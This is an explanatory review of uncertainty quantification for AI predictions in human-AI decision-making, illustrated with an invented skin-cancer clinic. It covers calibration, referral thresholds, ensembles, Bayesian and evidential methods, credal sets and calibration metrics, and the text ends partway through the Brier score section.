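# Uncertainty quantification for AI predictions in human-AI decision-making: techniques and remaining gaps in reliability and bias

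## What an uncertainty estimate is and why a person deciding with an AI needs one

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that measures how wrong a prediction may be. Machine-learning models now supply predictions to doctors, judges, lenders and content moderators, and in many of these settings a person still makes the final decision. Some of the predictions are wrong, and the person has to decide before anyone knows which. An uncertainty estimate is information supplied with a prediction that should help the person judge whether to rely on it. It may be a probability, a list of possible answers, a range of values, or a notice that the system offers no answer for this case.

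This section explains its vocabulary with an invented clinic. A family doctor photographs a skin lesion, an image model processes the photograph, and the doctor refers the patient to a specialist or sends them home. The clinic's figures are also invented, but the arrangement has real counterparts. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, an audit in Britain's National Health Service, covers 1,230 suspected skin cancers that an AI system assessed over three months from November 2024. An independent dermatologist reviewed 519 of those assessments. The other 711 cases went straight to an in-person appointment with the AI's suggested diagnosis.

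### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

The model's prediction is its answer, here "cancer" or "benign". Its confidence is the stated or implied probability that this prediction is correct. If the model assigns a lesion an 8% probability of cancer, it predicts "benign" with 92% confidence. The two numbers carry the same information but leave different impressions. A doctor who reads only "benign, 92%" may well send the patient home, which is probably a mistake with a disease as dangerous as melanoma.

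A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% probability turn out as predicted. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which also uses the example of a doctor with a skin-image model, describes calibration as a common minimum goal in such settings. Models are not automatically calibrated. A neural network that classifies images converts its internal scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and these look like probabilities whether or not they match observed frequencies.

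A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 1,000 invented patients have cancer. A model that ignores the photograph and outputs 4% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, because 4% of those patients do have cancer, but its output doesn't help anyone tell which patients have it. More generally, Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a predictor that always returns the overall frequency satisfies the definition of calibration just as well as one that returns the true probability for each case.

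The constant model lacks discrimination, which is how well the stated probabilities separate right predictions from wrong ones, whether or not they are calibrated. When the question is always "is this cancer?", a model discriminates well if it gives cancers higher probabilities than harmless lesions. Discrimination is not enough by itself either. A model that outputs 4% for every cancer and 1% for every harmless lesion separates the two perfectly, but a doctor who refers patients only above 5% would refer nobody. Anyone with a set of labelled cases could fix this model by mapping its two outputs to more accurate probabilities, but no mapping can make the constant model discriminate, because it outputs 4% for everyone.

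The usual performance figures don't show this difference. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad. The area under the ROC curve, the standard measure of discrimination in medicine, describes how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, but the model the doctor uses may be less well calibrated.

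An uncertainty estimate is biased when it errs systematically, which can happen in two ways. First, the error may run in the same direction everywhere. If 8% of the lesions to which the model assigns a 3% chance of cancer prove to be cancers, the model is overconfident, because its confidence in "benign" is 97% when it should be 92%. An underconfident model errs in the opposite direction. Second, the error may be larger for some groups of people than for others, even when the overall figures look fine. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 invented patients are over seventy and that 16 of them have cancer, compared with 24 of the 800 younger patients. The model that outputs 4% for everyone is still calibrated over the whole clinic, but the true frequency is 8% among the older patients, twice what the doctor reads, and 3% among the younger ones.

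That example also shows that a calibrated 4% is the frequency in a chosen group of cases, not strictly "this patient's risk". For this reason, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define calibration relative to a grouping of cases. If all cases form a single group, the model only has to match the overall frequency. As the groups get smaller, the requirement becomes stricter, until the model must match the true probability for every possible input.

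### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two lesions can look identical in a photograph when one is a melanoma and the other is harmless. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it remains however much data the model has, because the inputs do not determine the outcome. A doctor facing it should examine the patient further, since a different input, such as a biopsy, would settle the diagnosis. Epistemic uncertainty needs a different remedy because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for instance when the training images include very few lesions of some rare type. More or better data could reduce it, so a developer should collect more images.

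Researchers often write the distinction as a sum. Let Y be the diagnosis of a new lesion, D the training data, and J the unknown facts that govern how lesions and diagnoses go together. Then, on average over possible training sets,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew J, so it is aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information between J and Y, is how much knowing J would reduce the total uncertainty, so it is epistemic.

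The definition has to mention better data as well as more data because more data alone does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first region. The uncertainty about the second region is entirely epistemic by the formula above, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. No amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, if the invented clinic photographs only adults, a million more photographs of adults may not reduce the model's uncertainty about moles on children.

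The two terms have other problems. Some uncertainty stems from the design of the model, which may be too simple to capture the pattern however long it is trained. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes two schools of thought about this uncertainty. One counts it as aleatoric because the given model can never remove it, and the other does not, because a better model could. Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), found that researchers use each term for several distinct mathematical quantities, and concluded that two concepts are not enough for everything researchers use them to describe. The distinction is still useful for asking what would reduce the uncertainty in a given case, but a system that displays both an "aleatoric" and an "epistemic" percentage deserves more suspicion.

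### Sharing the decision

Nalisnick and colleagues sort human-AI teams into three workflows. In the most common one, a person, such as a doctor, sees the model's output and then decides. In the second, a formula or another model combines the person's judgement and the model's prediction into a single answer. Astronomers have used this approach to combine volunteers' classifications of supernova images with those of a neural network. In the third, each case goes to either the person or the model. Content moderation often works like this, with software removing the obvious violations and people handling the ambiguous posts. Passing a case from the model to a person is called deferral.

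All of these workflows depend on the uncertainty estimate, but at different points. When the model assists, the doctor has to read the estimate and weigh it sensibly. When the model's and doctor's judgments are combined, the estimate enters the calculation directly, so an error in it can affect the joint answer without anyone checking it. Deferral requires comparing the model's chance of being right on this case with the doctor's.

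The hope behind all of them is complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) expresses this in terms of losses, which are numerical penalties for error. The team's loss must be smaller than both the person's and the model's. Suppose a year of mistakes at the invented clinic adds up to a loss of 100 with the doctor alone, 90 with the model alone and 95 with both together. The team improves on the doctor, but this is not complementarity because the model would have done better alone. Research cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that human-AI teams perform worse on average than the better of their two members.

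To reach complementarity, the doctor must avoid both overreliance, which is following wrong AI advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct AI advice. Both are behaviours, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes them from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor who distrusts the model may still follow it because the waiting room is full. When doctor and model agree from the start, we can't tell whether the doctor relied on the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's.

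Judging reliance by outcomes can count a reasonable decision as overreliance. Suppose a model gives a lesion a 3% chance of being cancer, the figure is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor sends the patient home. If the lesion turns out to be cancer, the doctor has overrelied by the definition above, but this will happen with about three in every hundred such patients, however wisely the doctor behaves. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI wherever its expected performance is better than their own. That standard seems fairer to the doctor, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate how well both the person and the AI will perform. A calibrated confidence is the natural estimate of the AI's expected performance.

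### The referral threshold

How high should the probability of cancer be before the doctor refers? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless referral (a false positive), C_FN the cost of a missed cancer (a false negative), and p the probability of cancer. Correct decisions cost nothing. Referring is a mistake only if the lesion is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the lesion is cancer, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is the cheaper option when

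(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the invented clinic counts a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The model will predict "benign" for nearly all the lesions near that threshold, but the doctor should still refer many of them.

We can also use the rule to work out, from a threshold, how bad one error is relative to the other. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. People seldom set real thresholds from an explicit ratio like this. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, bases most of its recommendations for urgent cancer referral on a 3% risk. Its guideline group wanted a figure below 5%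 to improve diagnosis, and chose 3% after considering the financial and clinical costs. By the same formula, a 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral.

Now suppose the model outputs a 3% probability of cancer for a class of lesions of which 8% are cancers. Because 3% is below the 5% threshold, the doctor sends these patients home. The expected loss is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 per patient, whereas referring them would have had an expected loss of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92. The model's error therefore adds 0.60 per patient, more than half the loss from a needless referral.

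| True frequency of cancer | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of sending home | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.57 | Send home |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Equal |
| 8% | 0.92 | 1.52 | Refer |

*Costs per patient in the invented clinic.*

The table also shows the opposite case, in which the model outputs 8% where the truth is 3%. The doctor then refers at a cost of 0.97 instead of 0.57 and loses 0.40. In general, when the stated and true figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the loss is (C_FP + C_FN) times the distance between the *true* frequency and the threshold. The loss doesn't depend on how far the stated figure is from the threshold, so if the truth is 8%, outputs of 4% and 1% lead to the same loss. The 200 patients over seventy, whom the constant model places at 4%, each lose 0.60 in this way, and calibration over the clinic as a whole does not reduce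 that loss.

When the predicted and true probabilities fall on the same side of the decision threshold, the prediction error doesn't change the decision. A lesion with a true probability of 60% gets a referral whether the model outputs 30% or 90%. Flores and colleagues conclude that, for a single fixed threshold, cases predicted above it need only have a true frequency above it, and cases predicted below it a true frequency below it. But the right threshold can vary, since a needless procedure may do more harm to a frail patient, and another clinic may have longer queues for a specialist. Flores and colleagues therefore ask for calibration over a range of plausible thresholds, which is much less demanding than calibration everywhere but much more demanding than calibration at 5% alone.

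The rule also assumes that p reflects everything the doctor knows. Hullman and colleagues show that a calibrated probability supports the best decision when the person has no relevant information beyond the model's, but the family doctor usually has some. If the patient mentions that the mole has doubled in size within a month, the model's 3% may be an accurate frequency for photographs like this one but far too low for patients with that history. The doctor can then do worse by applying the threshold to the model's number than by relying on the examination.

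### Which form of uncertainty suits which decision

A probability is the most useful form when it is known how bad each kind of error would be. The doctor can put it into the formula, and a colleague who weighs the errors differently can use the same number. Simeone proves more generally that somebody who wants the best average outcome needs only the probabilities of the possible states and can discard everything else about the observation.

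A prediction set is a list of possible answers, such as "melanoma or psoriasis", given instead of a single answer. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Sets are useful when overlooking an alternative is dangerous. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using them to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky. Simeone shows that a suitable set also contains all the information a cautious decision-maker needs. Such a person wants the best result that can be guaranteed with, say, 90% probability, and so plans for the worst case in the set.

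A prediction set doesn't show how likely each of its members is, and a doctor who refers patients when the risk of melanoma exceeds 5% needs to know that. Suppose a lesion has a 92% probability of being psoriasis and an 8% probability of being melanoma. A set that must contain the true diagnosis with 90% probability can consist of psoriasis alone. The doctor would read it as an all-clear, although the risk of melanoma is above the referral threshold.

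An interval is the natural way to express uncertainty about a quantity. For example, a surgeon planning an operation may want to know how thick a melanoma is, and a range of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres (invented figures) allows a firmer plan than a range of 0.3 to 3 millimetres.

Abstention, where the model gives no answer, makes sense when a person can take over. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports a simulation in which a model was right on 92.4% of all cases. When the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty were set aside for a dermatologist, the model's accuracy on the rest rose to 95.1%, and with 20% set aside it reached 98.2%. These figures cover only the cases the model kept, so whether patients gain overall depends on how well the dermatologist handles the difficult cases set aside.

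What counts as "most uncertain" depends on the measure. Many measures peak at a probability of 50%, where the model rates both answers equally likely. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead measure uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after choosing the best available action. In the invented clinic, this is the smaller of the expected losses from referring and not referring. It is 0.50 for a lesion at 50% and peaks at 0.95 for a lesion at 5%. A lesion at 50% needs no second opinion before referral, since the doctor will refer it anyway. A second opinion is most useful near 5%. *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, an interview study of skin-cancer AI, reports a similar view among its participants. Patients, doctors and developers all found it hard to turn a continuous risk score into a yes-or-no referral, and several suggested a middle category of further assessment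 for lesions close to the threshold.

### The need as the National Academies described it

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the case for telling people how confident an AI system is. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote the report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it focuses on military operations. The committee called confidence in AI outputs "a significant part" of situation awareness, the field's term for a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. It distinguished uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about future events, and about whether a chosen action will work. In the clinic, these might be a blurred photograph, an ambiguous lesion, an unknown growth rate, and doubt over whether referral will help.

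The National Academies committee found some encouraging evidence. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, adding uncertainty information to a display raised the rate at which people correctly rejected an automated agent's advice by 14%, and the rate at which they correctly used it by only 2%, so most of the benefit was a reduction in overreliance. Other studies found no matching improvement in trust, and some found that displaying confidence changed how long people took to decide. The committee asked for research on how best to determine and present confidence, especially for systems that operate near the limits of their competence without indicating it.

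The National Academies committee was also wary of assuming that it is enough for people's trust to match a system's actual capabilities. Several of the studies it reviewed found that achieving this match did not by itself produce better results. One explanation its report cites is that the person and the machine may fail on the same cases. A doctor gains little from learning that the model's prediction about a lesion is uncertain if the doctor cannot judge the lesion either.

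## Estimating uncertainty with Bayesian methods, ensembles and single-pass methods

An image classifier usually outputs one set of probabilities per photograph. These are enough for the referral formula, but they don't show how well founded they are. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure because data are scarce. A doctor who reads "8%" from the clinic's model can't tell whether that figure is well supported or based on scarce data. Most of the methods below therefore produce several probabilities for the same lesion, or a distribution over them.

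### Why one classifier's output is not enough

Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's internal scores into probabilities. With two answers, only the gap between the scores matters, and the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−gap). A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training produces a single set of weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, by adjusting them until these probabilities fit the labelled photographs. Many other sets of weights would have fitted the same photographs about as well and given different answers for unfamiliar ones, but the softmax output of one network contains no information about those other sets.

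A model can even be most confident on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input keeps moving away from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays inside a single region, where the gap between the scores almost always keeps growing with distance. As the gap goes from 2 to 4 to 8, the probability rises from 88% to 98% to 99.97%. Photographs can't move away without limit because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. This rules out arbitrarily high confidence, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*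 (2021) notes, but the confidence can still be high.

### Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, set out the steps. The developer chooses a prior p(θ), which says how plausible each set of weights θ is before any data arrive, and a likelihood p(z | θ), the probability that a network with those weights assigns to a labelled case z. After n training cases, which together make up the data D, the posterior distribution is

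p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ).

Weights that gave the correct labels a high probability are now considered more likely. The developer draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the photograph through each resulting network and averages the predictions. When data are scarce, the posterior is wide and the networks tend to disagree, but it normally narrows around the best-fitting weights as data accumulate.

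Modern networks have millions of weights, so developers have to approximate the posterior. One approach adds random noise to each training step, which keeps the weights moving among plausible values. The Laplace approximation, which takes less computation, fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a trained network, often only those of its last layer. The result of any approximation depends on the prior and the likelihood. Simeone and Romano point out that the networks' disagreement is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if both are well specified, and that people often choose priors because they are easy to compute with.

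Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to help prevent overfitting. Developers normally disable it after training, but this method leaves it on for predictions. An input, such as a photograph, goes through the network perhaps 30 times with different units off each time, and developers use the spread of the 30 outputs to estimate the spread of the posterior. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction requires 30 passes. The method assumes that switching off units imitates real uncertainty about the weights. This is a strong assumption because the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, and at a rate of zero every pass would give the same output regardless of how uncertain the weights were.

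### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian alternative. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. When the networks predict a number, such as the thickness of a melanoma, each one outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

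The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs in several independent benchmarks. It adds that their advantage narrows once the members are well calibrated. A five-member ensemble also takes five times the computing of a single model, for both training and prediction. Ensembles can also perform poorly on small datasets. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), a five-member ensemble trained on 272 molecules had a prediction error 69% higher than that of a single evidential network, a type described below. A clinic with a few hundred photographs should compare an ensemble with a single evidential network before choosing the ensemble.

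### Splitting the total into noise and disagreement

Once there are several predictions for one lesion, we can apply the entropy formula from the previous section, with the network's weights in place of the unknown facts J:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + their disagreement.

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the choice of ensemble member. For a probability p of cancer, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when p is 50%. Suppose three members assess two lesions.

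| | Members' probabilities of cancer | Mean | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Lesion B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |

For lesion A, the members' entropies are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.61. The remaining 0.27 bits are disagreement.

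The doctor should refer both patients, since 70% is far above the 5% threshold. As *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes, the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an immediate decision, but it does affect what should happen next. For lesion B, the members' predictions agree that about seven in ten lesions like this are cancers, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, and a biopsy would help more than a second photograph or a similar model. For lesion A, the 70% is an average of conflicting predictions, so the doctor should give it less weight relative to the physical examination and check whether the photograph is unusual.

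Disagreement matters most when the members fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose they give a third lesion probabilities of 1%, 1% and 13%. The mean is 5%, so referring the patient and sending them home both have an expected loss of 0.95. Suppose also that a second opinion could establish which member was right, and that each was equally likely to be. The doctor would then send the patient home in two cases out of three, at an expected loss of 0.19, and refer in the third, at 0.87. The average is 0.42, so settling the disagreement reduces the expected loss by 0.53 per patient. Settling it for lesion A doesn't reduce the loss at all, because even the lowest probability is far above 5% and the doctor would refer the patient anyway. Yet the mutual information is 0.27 bits for lesion A and only 0.05 bits for the third lesion, so a doctor who sought second opinions in order of mutual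 information would check lesion A first.

### Distance-aware and evidential networks

Some methods try to get the same information from one network in roughly one pass. A network converts a photograph into a list of features before it computes scores, and distance-aware methods measure how far those features lie from the features of the training photographs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes several of these methods, including the Mahalanobis method, which fits bell-shaped clusters to the features of an existing network. Another, SNGP, changes the network so that its output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. SNGP also uses a constraint called spectral normalisation to limit how much the earlier layers can distort distances.

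These methods assume that a network's features preserve whatever makes a case unusual. A network trained to tell melanomas from moles may discard the details that would identify a rare tumour, making the tumour's features resemble those of the training cases.

Evidential networks output an amount of evidence as well as a probability. In the original classification method (Sensoy et al., 2018), the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence, e, for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. If S is the sum of these parameters, the probability of a class is (e + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. Suppose the clinic's model outputs 6 units of evidence for "cancer" and 2 for "benign". The parameters are 7 and 3, so the probability of cancer is 70% and the uncertainty is 2/10, or 0.2. With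 69 and 29 units, the probability is still 70%, but the uncertainty falls to 0.02. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extended the idea to numerical predictions.

Evidential networks are appealing largely because they need only one training run and one forward pass per prediction. The method assumes that a network can learn how much evidence it has from ordinary training data, which gives each case a single label and no measure of the evidence for it.

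### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no judgement about which is more likely. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) summarise such a set by its lower and upper probabilities and by its range of entropies. The simplest credal set for lesion A contains every probability of cancer from 0.3 to 0.9. Its entropy runs from 0.47 bits, at 0.9, to 1 bit, at 0.5, a range of 0.53 bits.

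Developers often build credal sets from the members of an ensemble, which takes as much computation as the ensemble itself. They then assume that the true probability lies somewhere in the set, rather than that the ensemble's average is the right summary. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small images with about fifty human labels each. Methods whose sets more often contained the distribution of human labels also produced larger, less informative sets.

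Credal sets suit a doctor who wants to limit the worst-case expected loss. For the lesion with ensemble members at 1%, 1% and 13%, the expected loss is at most 0.99 for referral but could be as high as 2.47 for sending the patient home. The cautious choice is therefore to refer, although the two options have equal expected loss under the average prediction.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated in practice?

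The decomposition is mathematically exact, but its two terms may not measure what their names suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that the disagreement term only estimates how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited new data, and that this estimate may be very poor.

Evidential networks have drawn the sharpest criticism. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that a common family of training objectives pushes the network towards a fixed target. In the usual version, the Dirichlet parameter for each class should equal 1 plus ν times the true probability of that class, where ν is the inverse of a setting the developer chooses. With two classes and ν = 100, the parameters add up to 102 and the uncertainty is about 0.02, whether the training set contains a thousand photographs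 or a million. In their experiments, the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant as the training data grew, although it should shrink. The aleatoric estimate changed with the developer's setting, although it should reflect the noise in the data.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples of simulated data and measured how much its predictions varied. This variation differed substantially from the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks. They also showed that the regularisation term, a part of the training objective that penalises low uncertainty, in effect sets the total amount of uncertainty to be shared among the training cases. They argued that the estimates can rank cases but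 have no quantitative meaning.

Defenders of evidential deep learning concede much of this criticism. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, give the method a Bayesian interpretation in which its output is "distributional uncertainty", or uncertainty about the class probabilities when the weights are fixed. They accept that this uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) presents a related method whose epistemic estimate does fall as the training set grows, but claims only that the estimate is useful for comparing cases. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to people's clicks on search results, also treats the estimate as a heuristic.

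The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest. A clinic that wants to send the most uncertain tenth of its photographs to a dermatologist needs only the ranking. But if a screen showed the doctor "epistemic uncertainty 2%", that number would mostly reflect the developer's choice of ν.

Methods other than evidential networks also have this problem. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on ImageNet, a large image collection. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. They concluded that the two estimates measure much the same thing.

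Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the true quantities may also be correlated, for instance when a model errs mostly on ambiguous images. They compared models with the distribution of human labels on CIFAR-10H and found a correlation of 0.87 between the true quantities, so a high correlation between estimates does not prove that a method has failed. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and estimated that at most 0.45 of the correlation on ImageNet was unavoidable. The objection therefore seems to weaken Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion more on some datasets than on others.

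Paplhám and colleagues also ran a more direct test. On two datasets where the true components clearly differ, they tested whether rejecting cases by a weighted sum of a method's two estimates worked better than rejecting them by either estimate alone. For the typical method, the best weighted sum closed only 4% of the remaining gap to the ideal on one dataset and 9% on the other. This is stronger evidence against current decompositions than the correlation is, but it comes from only two datasets and relies on human labels to approximate the truth. For skin lesions, those labels could be unreliable because dermatologists may all agree on a diagnosis that a biopsy would overturn.

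Young proved that disagreement among an ensemble's members can shrink to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, if the training procedure leads them all to the same answer. In another setting, closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement is only the random variation in the starting weights, multiplied by a factor the developer sets. Five members that agree about a child's mole may all have learned the same wrong rule from photographs of adults.

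Separation may still be possible. Mucsányi and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to estimate unfamiliarity and an ordinary classifier's output to estimate ambiguity, and the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. They consider this approach promising, and it fits the clinic's needs better than splitting a single number in two.

### How the methods compare in recent benchmarks

Hofman and colleagues tested the main families of methods on three tasks. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at the first, abstention on ImageNet, so softmax output ranks familiar cases quite well despite its faults. The methods that beat it included ensembles and credal methods. On images very unlike the training data, deep ensembles and one credal method clearly outperformed the single network. Evidential methods did badly on both of these tasks.

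That result partly conflicts with the older benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which evidential methods were considerably better than the others at predicting which answers were wrong. They lost this advantage when the benchmark scored abstention, because their answers were less accurate to begin with.

The third task was choosing which cases to label next, which is supposed to be the natural use of epistemic uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, most methods did worse than an ordinary network that picked cases at random. On small images, ensembles did best, but mainly because they were better predictors. Total uncertainty generally worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty alone.

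How well a method's epistemic uncertainty estimates work on one task is a poor predictor of how well they work on another. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified avoidable error, meaning error that a perfect predictor would not make. On CIFAR-10H, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking for detecting mildly unfamiliar images, and 0.04 with the ranking for very unfamiliar ones. The rankings were stable when the experimenters repeated the training, so chance doesn't explain the mismatch. A claim that a method is "best at epistemic uncertainty" should therefore specify the task.

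### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much access the user has to the model. A clinic that buys a model and sees only its outputs can't leave dropout on, read the features or retrain the model. It can correct the stated probabilities with its own labelled cases, as the next section explains, and it might combine the model with a second vendor's as a crude two-member ensemble. Users of language models can also sample repeated answers, which a later section covers.

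| Method | Training runs | Passes per photograph | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | None beyond the original | 1 | The network's features and held-out labelled cases |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | Many, such as 30 | A network trained with dropout |
| SNGP | 1 | 1 | Control over the network's design |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Control over the output layer and training objective |
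| Deep ensemble, or a credal set built from one | Several, such as 5 | The same number | The training data and the computing budget |
| Distilled ensemble | Several, plus 1 | 1 | The same as for an ensemble |

*Typical requirements; the numbers are illustrative.*

If the system only needs to set aside doubtful cases among familiar ones, the developer should start with the single network and switch only if another method does better on the clinic's own cases. If the system must also flag unfamiliar cases, an ensemble is the safest default if the budget allows. Distillation helps when predictions must be fast, for example on a phone. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on different random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's epistemic estimate behaved as it should, and its results were close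 to the best among the evidential methods they compared.

The developer should also test the chosen method on the kinds of unfamiliar cases the clinic expects, such as children's moles or photographs from a new camera. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis method detected corrupted images best, but it was also the only method trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared when the test used corruptions one level more severe.

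## Making stated probabilities match observed frequencies

None of the methods in the previous section guarantees calibration. To check whether outcomes its model rates 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, a clinic has to compare stated probabilities with actual outcomes in calibration data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. It can then use the same data to correct the probabilities.

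Suppose a clinic compares a model's diagnoses of 100 lesions with those of specialists. The model's stated confidence was 90% for 60 of the lesions, and it was right on 45 of them (75%). Its stated confidence was 60% for the other 40, and it was right on 26 of them (65%).

### Measuring the mismatch

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point at 90% falls 15 percentage points below the diagonal (overconfidence) and the point at 60% lies 5 percentage points above it (underconfidence). Real models output many different values, so analysts sort predictions into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and plot one point per bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how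 many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may come from a bin with only three lesions.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

*LiST* (2026) describes a signed version that drops the absolute values. By convention, overconfidence counts as positive, so the net overconfidence here is 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07.

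The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. Over the 100 lesions the average is 0.218, and lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability = 0.2059 − 0.0024 + 0.0145.

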